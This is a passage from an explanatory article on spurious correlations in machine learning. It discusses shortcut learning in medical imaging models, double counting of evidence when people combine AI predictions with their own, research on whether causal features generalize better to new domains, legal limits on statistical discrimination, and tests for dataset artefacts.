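The last figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, is consistent with guessing. The model had apparently been predicting fractures almost entirely from signs of who the patient was and how the hospital had handled the case. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this. Another model, which used hospital variables and no image, had an AUC of 0.89, higher than the image model's.

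Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia, and got a very different result. The model's AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and fully matched images, although there were fewer variables to match on. Gale's team had twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures, compared with 3% at Mount Sinai. They also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution. Badgeley and colleagues had only 572 training images with fractures and reduced each image to ten numbers before the final prediction. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed, but the Adelaide result shows that a fracture model need not depend on such clues.

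### Counting the same evidence twice

Even the Mount Sinai model's predictions contained real information, since older patients and those who have recently fallen break their hips more often. The problem comes when a radiologist combines the prediction with the patient's age.

Suppose the odds of a fracture are 1:32 before accounting for the patient's age, which is about the 3% rate at Mount Sinai. The patient is old, which multiplies the odds by 4, to 1:8. The model then gives a high score, which on average also multiplies the odds by 4. If the score reflects a crack in the bone, the radiologist should multiply again, to 1:2. But if the score reflects only the patient's age, the odds should stay at 1:8. Multiplying again would count age twice and wrongly raise the estimated probability from 11% to 33%.

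*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake *correlation neglect*: a person takes agreement between two sources as independent confirmation. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how much weight the two sources should have. They express each source's evidence as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds, and add the two with weights:

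ℓ = w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A

H stands for the human and A for the AI. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. When the two sources are equally informative, the right weight for each is 1/(1 + λ). In the hip example, both age and the model's score multiply the odds by 4, which gives:

| Overlap λ | Weight on each source | Combined factor | Correct odds of fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
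| 0 | 1 | 16 | 1:2 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | about 6.3 | about 1:5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 1:8 |

Someone who ignores the overlap uses weights of 1 in every row and always arrives at 1:2. Kong and colleagues show that a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate. But the effect on yes-or-no decisions may be small. In their model, if a worker is right 84% of the time alone and the AI repeats half of the worker's evidence and adds nothing new, counting that half twice reduces accuracy to about 83%.

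Badgeley and colleagues also found a modest loss in performance when they simulated a doctor who combined the image model's prediction with the five patient traits as if they were independent. The simulated doctor's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the traits together. The traits alone gave an AUC of 0.79, so the image model would have helped even a doctor who counted some evidence twice. AUC measures only how well the predictions rank patients, so it would miss much of the harm from exaggerated probabilities.

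People do seem to make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their assessments improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information.

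These two errors can partly cancel out, because someone who gives the AI too little weight also adds less when counting evidence twice. Kong and colleagues therefore warn that persuading people to trust an AI more will not always make them more accurate. They also analysed a separate experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, although people gave the chatbot only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Overlap was fairly low in that experiment, so lack of trust was probably the bigger problem.

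Double counting can happen without a spurious feature, such as when a radiologist and a model look at the same shadow on a lung. But the radiologist would expect that overlap, and has little reason to suspect that a score from an X-ray reflects which department ordered it. The objection applies only if a person combines the prediction with other information. Badgeley and colleagues say that a fully autonomous system can benefit from patient and hospital variables, whether or not anyone knows that it uses them. Another solution is to give the model those variables openly and let it combine all the evidence, as in the version that scored 0.86.

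### Frequencies change more readily than meanings

The objections so far apply even if a correlation never changes. Another objection is that the correlation may well change when a model moves to a new setting. Eisenstein argues that the frequencies of words and topics tend to differ between settings, while basic facts about the language stay the same.

In Eisenstein's toy grammar, α measures the strength of the link between topic and sentiment. A rule that labels every pizza review positive and every sushi review negative is right (1 + α)/2 of the time, which is 80% when α is 0.6 and 20% among reviewers for whom α is −0.6. A rule based on the verb and the adjective is right for both values of α.

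Eisenstein connects this to a more general principle, *sparse mechanism shift*, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues formulated in 2021. It holds that a complex system usually consists of smaller independent parts, and that a change of setting alters only a few of them. For example, a hospital can change which department takes the X-rays without changing what a broken bone looks like. A model that relies on the appearance of the break is affected by fewer such changes than one that relies on the department.

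A model that has learned a frequency will keep using it after the frequency changes. Suppose the cow-and-camel model is used in a region where only 60% of the animals stand on their usual ground. Sand should now divide the odds of a cow by 1.5, which lowers the odds for a cow-like animal from 9:1 to 6:1. The model still divides by 19, gets 9:19 and labels the animal a camel.

Knowing whether a relationship is causal is not enough to predict whether it will last. The link between tides and moonlight is not causal but is very stable, and features that do not cause the label often still improve predictions in new places. Word meanings can change, as the meaning of "terrific" did over 150 years and the meaning of "soft" does between online forums. The effect of asthma on recorded deaths is causal, but a hospital could change it in a day by adopting a new admission policy. So it is often more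 useful to ask which parts of the process are likely to change than only whether a feature is a cause.

### Some accurate predictions are unfair or unlawful

Even a stable, fully understood correlation can be an unacceptable basis for treating people differently. In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension fund that required women to contribute more than men. The department had concluded from mortality tables and its own records that its 2,000 female employees would live a few years longer on average than its 10,000 male employees, so the women's pensions would cost more.

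The Court accepted that women as a class live longer, but held that the policy was illegal sex discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to LSD.Law's case summary, *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*, the law protects individuals from being treated merely as members of a class, even when the generalisation about the class is true. More data would not have helped the department, because nobody disputed the statistics.

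This resembles the complaint about exceptions, since a woman who died soon after retiring would have paid more and received little. But the ruling also protected women who lived as long as the tables predicted. It did not depend on how often the prediction was wrong, or on whether sex itself caused the difference in lifespan.

The law is less settled when a rule doesn't mention a protected group. For example, a lender might use an applicant's neighbourhood, which predicts repayment but also correlates with race. Under the legal theory of *disparate impact*, such a rule can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use this theory under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *CFPB Final Rule Revises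 ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026 and that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the regulator's interpretation. A lender's use of the same correlation could therefore be open to challenge one year but not the next.

Unequal treatment can also result from a feature that seems unrelated to a protected group. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why models that detect pneumothorax perform differently for men and women. In both chest X-ray collections it used, the share of images with chest drains differed by sex. In one collection, the performance gap between men and women was significant with the natural mix of drains, but not after the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common. They concluded that reliance on drains caused a large part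 of the gap, although a non-significant result does not prove that the remaining gap was zero.

The fairness objection depends on the decision as well as the feature. Charging women more for a pension was unlawful. A doctor who uses a patient's sex to estimate their risk of breast cancer also relies on a difference between groups, but few people would object, because the patient benefits from the more accurate estimate.

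## When is it right to predict from a correlation that is not causal?

If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, the only objection to incidental correlations that still matters is that they may fail in a new setting. Many researchers have therefore recommended predicting from causes, which they expect to have the same effects in another hospital, state or year. Tests on real data have given this advice little support.

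### Sixteen tests of causal features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had a natural division into domains, so they could train models in some domains and test them in another. They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. In one task, the target was whether a person had a diabetes diagnosis, and the domains were racial groups:

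| Group | Rule | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them | Obesity, current smoking, diet, exercise |
| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

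Obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treating diabetes encourages people to get cover.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models of many types. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less between domains than that of models with only the causal features. Causal features gave the smaller drop in just one task, predicting hospital deaths, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

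Methods designed to find causal relationships, such as invariant risk minimization, did not help either. These methods never beat standard models that used the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them.

The groups of causal features were often very small, which explains part of the result. Two intensive-care tasks each had 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed five as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal features predicted so little that models using them made the same prediction for nearly everyone.

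The arguably causal features are a fairer comparison. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same groups on eight of the datasets. With XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, average accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. For three of the other four methods, accuracy was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points higher with the arguably causal features than with the full set. So most of the improvement came from features that may well be causes, and the clearly non-causal ones made little difference on average.

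Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random selections of features for each task. None did significantly better than the full set, except a few in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those few all left out the skill the question tested (rounding, for example), which is almost certainly a cause of getting the answer right.

### How a feature can be useless alone and useful in combination

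Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. Models that used only these features were no better than always guessing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call "astounding".

For example, suppose one person in nine has diabetes, so the odds are 1:8. Obesity multiplies the odds by 4, high cholesterol multiplies them by 3, and the two are independent once we know whether the person has diabetes.

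| What the model knows | Odds of diabetes | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1:8 (11%) | No diabetes |
| High cholesterol | 3:8 (27%) | No diabetes |
| Obesity | 4:8 (33%) | No diabetes |
| Both | 12:8 (60%) | Diabetes |

Used alone, cholesterol never changes the best guess, so it doesn't improve accuracy, but it does change the guess for people who are also obese. For the same reason, a model that uses a few weak causes can predict the majority outcome for everyone.

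Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why such combinations can keep working in other domains. Suppose two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, but within each kind, the share with diabetes is the same in both domains. The best guess for each kind is then the same in both, whether or not the features that identify the kind cause diabetes. Describing each person more fully may make this assumption more realistic.

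### Which features changed between domains?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that these datasets did not meet the conditions under which causal features should do better. For three of the tasks in which using all the features had helped most, they examined how much each feature's relationship with the target changed between domains. In the income data, this relationship changed a lot for place of birth and race, although Nastl and Hardt had classed both as causal. In the public health insurance data, it also changed a lot for age and difficulties with thinking or eyesight. It barely changed for many non-causal features.

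Machlanski and colleagues take this to mean that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on important confounders. But a genuine cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which may have improved results in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

Reddy and colleagues develop the explanation based on missing confounders. A state's economic policies, for example, might affect both household income and who receives food stamps, but the dataset doesn't record those policies, so the relationship between income and food stamps changes from state to state. Other features that the policies affect can partly stand in for the missing information, even if they have no effect on food stamps themselves. Reddy and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, adding such features makes the relationship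 between the inputs and the target more stable.

Machlanski and colleagues defend the theory well, but it offers limited help to a developer. The theory applies when the data include all the relevant causes, which they acknowledge is rare.

### How much change is too much?

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the non-causal features do become misleading. They generated the target y from

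y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and a and b are fixed weights. The number s controls how r relates to y. They trained linear models with s = 1. When s was still 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better. When they reversed the relationship by setting s to −1, the model that used only x did better.

We can also calculate the error between these two cases. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero, and b·r and the noise each have variance 1. A model that uses only x omits the term s(b·r), so its expected squared error is s² + 1. A model that uses all the features has the weights learned at s = 1, so its expected squared error is (s − 1)² + 1.

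| s in the test data | Error using only x | Error using all features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The model with all the features does better whenever s is above 0.5, so in this setting a correlation is worth using if it keeps more than half its strength. If the correlation reverses, using it makes predictions much worse.

The simulation is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, because its results depend on whether a relationship is stable. The equation calculates y from x and r in the same way, so only their names make x causal and r not. The results would be the same if r were a cause whose effect had reversed.

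Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example where the non-causal features really are effects of the target. They model skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

Each noise term has a variance of 1. In a new population, the causes and the first symptom, X₃, all shift upwards by t. The shift in the causes does no harm, because Y moves with them. But X₃ is now too high for any given value of Y, while X₄ relates to Y as before. The expected squared errors in the new population are:

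| Features in the model | Error |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The causes and the stable symptom, X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The causes leave the noise in Y unexplained, and each symptom provides some information about it. The full model gives X₃ a weight of 1/3, so the shift moves its predictions by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the error. It is still the best of the three models when t is below about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise, and it beats the model with only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. The model with only the causes is never the best here, because adding the stable symptom always halves its error.

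A developer usually doesn't know t, but could label a few examples from the new population and compare the models on them. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors. Large shifts therefore take few labels to detect. Small differences take more, but choosing the wrong model then adds little error.

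Relying on correlations can still make predictions worse in real data. *CAFE* (2026) used US census data to compare methods that build new features from existing ones. It tested models trained on California data in Texas and Ohio, and models trained on 2014 data in 2018. In two of these three shifts, a method guided by correlations did worse than a model with only the original features. One possible reason is that searching through many combinations finds more patterns peculiar to the training data. Keeping an ordinary non-causal feature such as cholesterol is less risky than searching for anything that predicts the target.

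### Default assumptions in language

Readers rely on correlations that can fail, because writers leave so much unsaid. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite an estimate that a text explicitly states only about 12% of the information it conveys. Readers supply much of the rest from assumptions about what is usually true. For example, they assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, and that if a statue doesn't fit into a suitcase, the statue is too large. These assumptions can be wrong if the gift is unwelcome or the suitcase has awkward compartments.

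A dataset builder could try to remove the assumption that people are happy to receive gifts by including as many disappointed recipients as happy ones. A model trained on these examples could still learn from the context when a gift is unwelcome. But if a story said only that a woman received a gift, the model would be no more likely to predict that she was pleased than that she was disappointed. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this would make the model worse at understanding language, because it should infer the most probable context when the text doesn't provide one.

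They accept that default assumptions cause mistakes. For example, many people think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, perhaps because a country's largest city is often its capital. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between occupations and gender, where they want to discourage models from relying on what is common.

When important context is missing, Schwartz and Stanovsky would often prefer that a model abstain or ask a question. Their example is the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer could be pleased or disappointed. They gave the sentence to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that other researchers had trained further to classify film reviews, and it labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for explaining the prediction all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most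 influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that this is only one example. They suspect that forcing a model to choose from a fixed set of labels encourages such guesses, because the model loses nothing by guessing.

Whether a model should guess or ask depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a question. Suppose that a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a question, and that asking always produces the right answer. The model should then ask whenever its best guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If 95% of people who receive gifts are happy, the model should assume that the woman in the story is happy too. In the earlier example of an animal that looks like a cow but stands on sand, the best guess was a camel, with a 32% chance of being wrong, so the model should ask.

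This rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. RoBERTa put its chance of error on the film sentence at 0.01%, so it would have asked a question only if a mistake were 10,000 times as bad as having to ask. Allowing a model to abstain does little good if it assigns high probabilities to its guesses.

### Learning what a feature means in a new place

A model can also adjust to a feature whose meaning changes, instead of either trusting it or ignoring it. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, developed a way to do this without any labels from the new environment. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, has four main steps:

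1. Train a classifier on features whose relationship with the label stays the same across the training environments.
2. Use it to guess the labels of unlabelled examples from the new environment.
3. Measure how the unstable feature relates to these guesses, and correct for the guesses that are wrong.
4. Combine the stable and unstable features to make the final predictions.

With two classes, 0 and 1, the correction is

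P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where U is the unstable feature, Y is the true label and Ŷ is the guess. ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of correct guesses for the two classes. Suppose the guesses are right 75% of the time for both classes, and that 30% of the examples with a certain value of U receive a guess of 1. The formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5, or 10%. In this environment, that value of U is therefore a 90% reliable sign of class 0, and a better guide than the classifier that revealed it.

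Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with similar numbers. The stable feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable one agreed with it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. On the test examples, a model trained in the usual way had an accuracy of about 10%, and one that used only the stable feature had an accuracy of about 75%. With the adjustment, accuracy rose to 89%.

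The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the adjustment added two to three percentage points in each style. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, it had no clear advantage over other methods once the researchers had tuned them all properly.

Their proof assumes that the stable feature is stable and helps predict the label. It also assumes that, among examples with the same label, the stable and unstable features are independent. The second assumption could fail if the cows' colour blends in with sand. The classifier would then misclassify more of the cows on sand as camels, and the method would underestimate how common cows are there. A mild violation may not matter much, since the method also reached 89% on an artificial dataset that broke this assumption.

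Other methods infer the environment from a group of unlabelled inputs. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) give a model the unlabelled examples it has encountered so far as context for the next prediction, and report significant improvements in new environments. According to *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), a group of inputs improves predictions only if it reveals more about the environment than a single input does. Developers can also use the group to detect an unfamiliar environment and switch to a more cautious model.

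If labels are available, the best approach depends on how many there are. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases and described why a treatment can be an unstable predictor. Drugs called vasopressors raise blood pressure, and this effect should be much the same everywhere. But doctors give them to very ill patients, so the drugs also correlate with death, and this correlation can change with hospital policy.

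A hospital with very few labelled patients of its own did best with a model trained elsewhere. With more patients, it did better to refit that model to its own data, and with enough patients, the outside data added nothing. For models trained elsewhere, Londschien and colleagues also tried penalising differences in average error between the training databases. This helped most when the new hospital's patients were very different from those in the training data.

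All these adjustments update the model's estimate of how often a feature accompanies a label, but they don't prevent errors on the exceptions. A model that has correctly learned how rarely cows stand on sand in a new region may still misclassify most of the cows that do.

### Conditions for using a non-causal correlation

Nastl and Hardt measured average accuracy, which does not show who bears the errors or whether acting on a prediction would help anyone. They themselves mention pneumonia deaths as a problem where causal methods may be useful. Their results support using a non-causal correlation when these conditions also hold:

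- *The prediction is a forecast or a measurement.* Nobody will use it to choose an action that could change the outcome, or the developer has separate evidence about what the action would do.
- *The correlation should keep most of its strength.* Data from several places or years can show how much it has varied, and a few labelled examples from the new setting can reveal a large change. If it could plausibly reverse, the model should re-estimate it or leave it out.
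- *Errors on the exceptions are not much worse than other errors.* In the cow-and-camel counts, the background rule is the better choice only while an error on an exception is less than about 2.1 times as bad as any other.
- *The user does not already have the information.* Otherwise, the model should combine all the evidence itself, or the user should know what its prediction is based on.

The law may still forbid using a feature that meets all four conditions, as it did with sex in pension contributions.

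The same feature can be suitable for one purpose but not another. In the diabetes data, people with health insurance may be more likely to have a diagnosis. A health department could reasonably use insurance to estimate how many people in a neighbouring county have been diagnosed, after checking that the relationship is similar there.

A clinic deciding whom to invite for a blood test should not use the model this way. People without insurance probably see doctors less often, so more of their diabetes may go undetected. The model would give them low scores, so the clinic would not invite them. They would then remain undiagnosed, and the model's predictions would look correct when compared with the records.

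## How can one test whether a correlation is confined to one dataset?

A correlation is a sound basis for predictions only if it holds where the model will be used. Developers can check this by screening a single dataset for suspicious clues or by comparing data from different sources. All of these tests can mislead, because a dataset artefact is only one of several possible causes of a given result.

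### Counting again in new data

The most direct test is to collect new examples from the intended population and measure the correlation again. Other people should write or label the new examples, using different sources and instructions. If the feature no longer predicts the label, the correlation was probably an artefact of the original dataset.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cat" appears in 300 hypotheses in one dataset, and 240 of them (80%) are contradictions. In a new dataset it appears in 20 hypotheses, and 8 of them (40%) are contradictions. If the three labels are equally common, about 33% of the hypotheses containing a word unrelated to the label would be contradictions. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from about 22% to 61%, which excludes 80% but includes 33%. The correlation is therefore clearly weaker in the new data, but 20 occurrences are too few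 to show whether it has disappeared.

A correlation that persists in a second dataset may still be an artefact if the same habits shaped both datasets. This may be why negation words predicted contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI. The test also requires someone to suspect the feature in advance and detect it in both datasets, which is easy for a word but hard for a faint texture in an X-ray.

### Screening every word

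The z statistic that Gardner and colleagues applied to SNLI does not require a suspect, because it checks every word's share of each label against the expected one third. Testing 28,000 words at the 1% significance level would flag about 280 of them by chance alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided the 1% by 28,000, a safeguard known as the *Bonferroni correction*, which raises the threshold for z to about 5. The share that a word needs to reach this threshold depends on how common it is:

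| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label needed for a flag |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

A rare word can therefore escape detection despite a strong correlation, and a very common word can exceed the threshold because of a tiny imbalance. More words also exceed the threshold in larger datasets. When Gardner and colleagues took a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words exceeded it, although the workers' habits were the same.

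A flagged feature predicts the label in this dataset, but it may also predict it elsewhere. Gardner and colleagues also applied the statistic to phrases that could belong to either a verb or a noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. When the verb was "have" and the phrase began with "of", the phrase was almost always labelled as belonging to the noun. They do not count this as an artefact, because a phrase with "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or unusual English. The correlation would presumably appear in any large collection of modern text.

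To check whether a correlation is confined to one dataset, a developer could replace the expected one third with the word's share in an independent dataset, and allow for the uncertainty in that share too. The statistic would then test whether the two datasets differ, instead of whether one of them is unbalanced.

### Removing the part that should matter

A *partial-input baseline* is a model trained on inputs with an essential part removed. If it still predicts the labels better than guessing, the rest of the input contains clues to the label. For example, one classifier labelled 67% of SNLI hypotheses correctly without the premises.

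The equivalent for photographs is to cover the animal and train a model on the background. In the cow-and-camel set, such a model would be right 95% of the time, even though the link between cows and grass is not an artefact. The baseline detects a clue but does not show how widely it holds, which the developer can test by running the same model on independently collected data. If a model that reads only SNLI hypotheses does no better than guessing on another team's hypotheses, its clues were probably specific to SNLI.

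A low score from a baseline that sees only part of the input does not prove that a dataset is free of artefacts. One that reads a single sentence of a pair cannot detect how many words the two share, and a weak baseline may miss clues that a larger model would find. Removing part of the input can also leave clues behind. For example, blacking out a cow in an image still leaves its outline visible.

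Gardner and colleagues tested a language model trained on SNLI by giving it a single word and leaving the rest of the input empty. The average probability it assigned to entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated with it. They note that such unnatural inputs may not show how the model treats the same words in full sentences.

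### Identifying the source

One can also train a model to identify which dataset an example came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, revived this test, which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros had introduced in 2011. They trained a network on a million images from each of three large web collections to identify which collection an image came from. It was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew several pretend datasets from a single collection. With enough images, networks could not learn to distinguish these, so memorisation does not explain the original result.

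High accuracy shows that the collections differ, but the difference may be trivial. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) noticed that the three collections contained images of different sizes. Shrinking an image to a network's standard input size leaves faint traces of its original size. The researchers generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in one of the collections. Three networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to that collection. Networks trained only on the distortions from resizing identified the source 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the images themselves.

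Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content, without using the collection names. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, so the researchers concluded that source classifiers greatly exaggerate differences in content. Grouping may understate these differences, because collections can differ in content without forming separate groups. A simple classifier trained on the same content features identified the correct collection 67% of the time, although those features may also retain traces of image size.

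Developers mainly need to know whether a recognisable source affects the model's main task. This can happen when sources have different label rates, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, studied an extreme case. They started with 5,997 breast-screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, of which 149 were suspicious, and added only abnormal images from two other collections. On new patients from the province, the AUC fell from 0.737 to about 0.64 with either extra collection and to 0.620 with both. A source classifier could separate the three collections almost perfectly, even though all the images had been processed the same way.

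Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest that the extra images led the screening model to detect the source instead of the disease, but another of their results fits this explanation poorly. A model that treated unfamiliar-looking images as abnormal should have done very well on test sets that included abnormal images from the other collections, but the AUCs on those sets were only about 0.65. Each training batch contained a fixed number of abnormal images, so the added ones may have displaced the local examples that the model needed most. A source classifier shows that a shortcut is available, but showing that another model uses it requires a separate test.

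### The COVID-19 X-ray case

An *external test* evaluates a finished model on data from a source that contributed nothing to its training. If the score falls sharply, the model may have learned correlations that exist only in its training data.

In 2020, several research teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these teams had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections would then predict the diagnosis perfectly. To investigate, they assembled two datasets:

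| Dataset | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120, from one American hospital |
| II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I resembled the data other teams had used. A network trained on it did very well on new images from the same dataset, but lost half its predictive performance on Dataset II.

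DeGrave and colleagues expected Dataset II to contain fewer misleading clues, because all its images came from one region of Spain and the same research team had published them. Yet networks trained on Dataset II also did well on new images from that dataset and poorly on Dataset I. Dataset II's images with and without COVID-19 still came from different periods and different sets of hospitals.

A network can score poorly on external data without having relied on such differences, so DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Images in publications usually show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. The gap remained when the researchers counted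 only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Edits to individual images, such as swapping the left and right markers, gave further evidence of shortcuts.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment after cropping each X-ray to the lungs, which removes most markers and text. They trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia:

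| Sources of the training images | AUC, new images from the same sources | AUC, images from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 from Germany, pneumonia from the United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| COVID-19 and pneumonia from the same Spanish region | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The score of 0.38 is stronger evidence of a misleading clue than an ordinary drop would be. If the new images were merely harder to read, the score should have moved towards 0.5, the value for guessing. A score well below 0.5 means that the network usually ranked pneumonia patients above COVID-19 patients, so some clue's association with COVID-19 had probably reversed between the sources.

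### Other reasons for a lower score

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* includes a larger set of external tests, covering seven network designs and four public X-ray collections. Its results also allow a comparison that many external tests lack, between a model from elsewhere and a model trained on the test collection's own source. These are the AUCs for one of the designs, averaged over six labels:

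| Test images from | Trained on PadChest (Spain) | Trained on the same collection as the test images |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.814 | 0.921 |
| CheXpert | 0.646 | 0.848 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.578 | 0.879 |

The PadChest model's AUC falls by 0.298 on CheXpert. A model trained on CheXpert has an AUC of only 0.848 there, so about 0.10 of the drop may reflect harder images or less reliable labels. The remaining 0.20 is specific to the PadChest model. This split is approximate, because a model trained on CheXpert can score higher by using CheXpert's artefacts.

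Artefacts may not explain all of the remaining 0.20 either. After processing, PadChest contained only 48 images of pneumothorax, compared with 1,462 in CheXpert, so the Spanish model had few examples of that condition to learn from. The collections also used different software to extract labels from radiologists' reports. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of labels from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, they disagreed with many.

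Some measures fall because of the threshold a developer chose for turning the model's scores into yes-or-no answers. Thresholds chosen on one collection often produced many false alarms on another. This problem is easier to fix, because a hospital could correct the threshold using some labelled images of its own, without changing what the model had learned. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is more useful for this test.

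An external score can also be higher than the internal one. A different network trained on CheXpert had an AUC of 0.816 on CheXpert and 0.880 on PadChest. The PadChest images were probably easier to classify, since every network trained on PadChest scored above 0.92 on them. A developer who ran only this external test could miss artefacts that lowered the score by less than the easier images raised it.

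### When two datasets share an artefact

Testing a model on a second dataset cannot expose its reliance on a correlation that also holds there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues examined this problem in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025). They studied question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage of text. Models often use shortcuts for this task, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question.

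Researchers collected models trained on SQuAD, a popular question-answering dataset, and split its test examples by whether a given shortcut would find the answer. A model that relies on the shortcut should do worse on the examples where the shortcut fails. They ranked the models by this drop, averaged over five shortcuts, and compared that ranking with how the models ranked by score on five other datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

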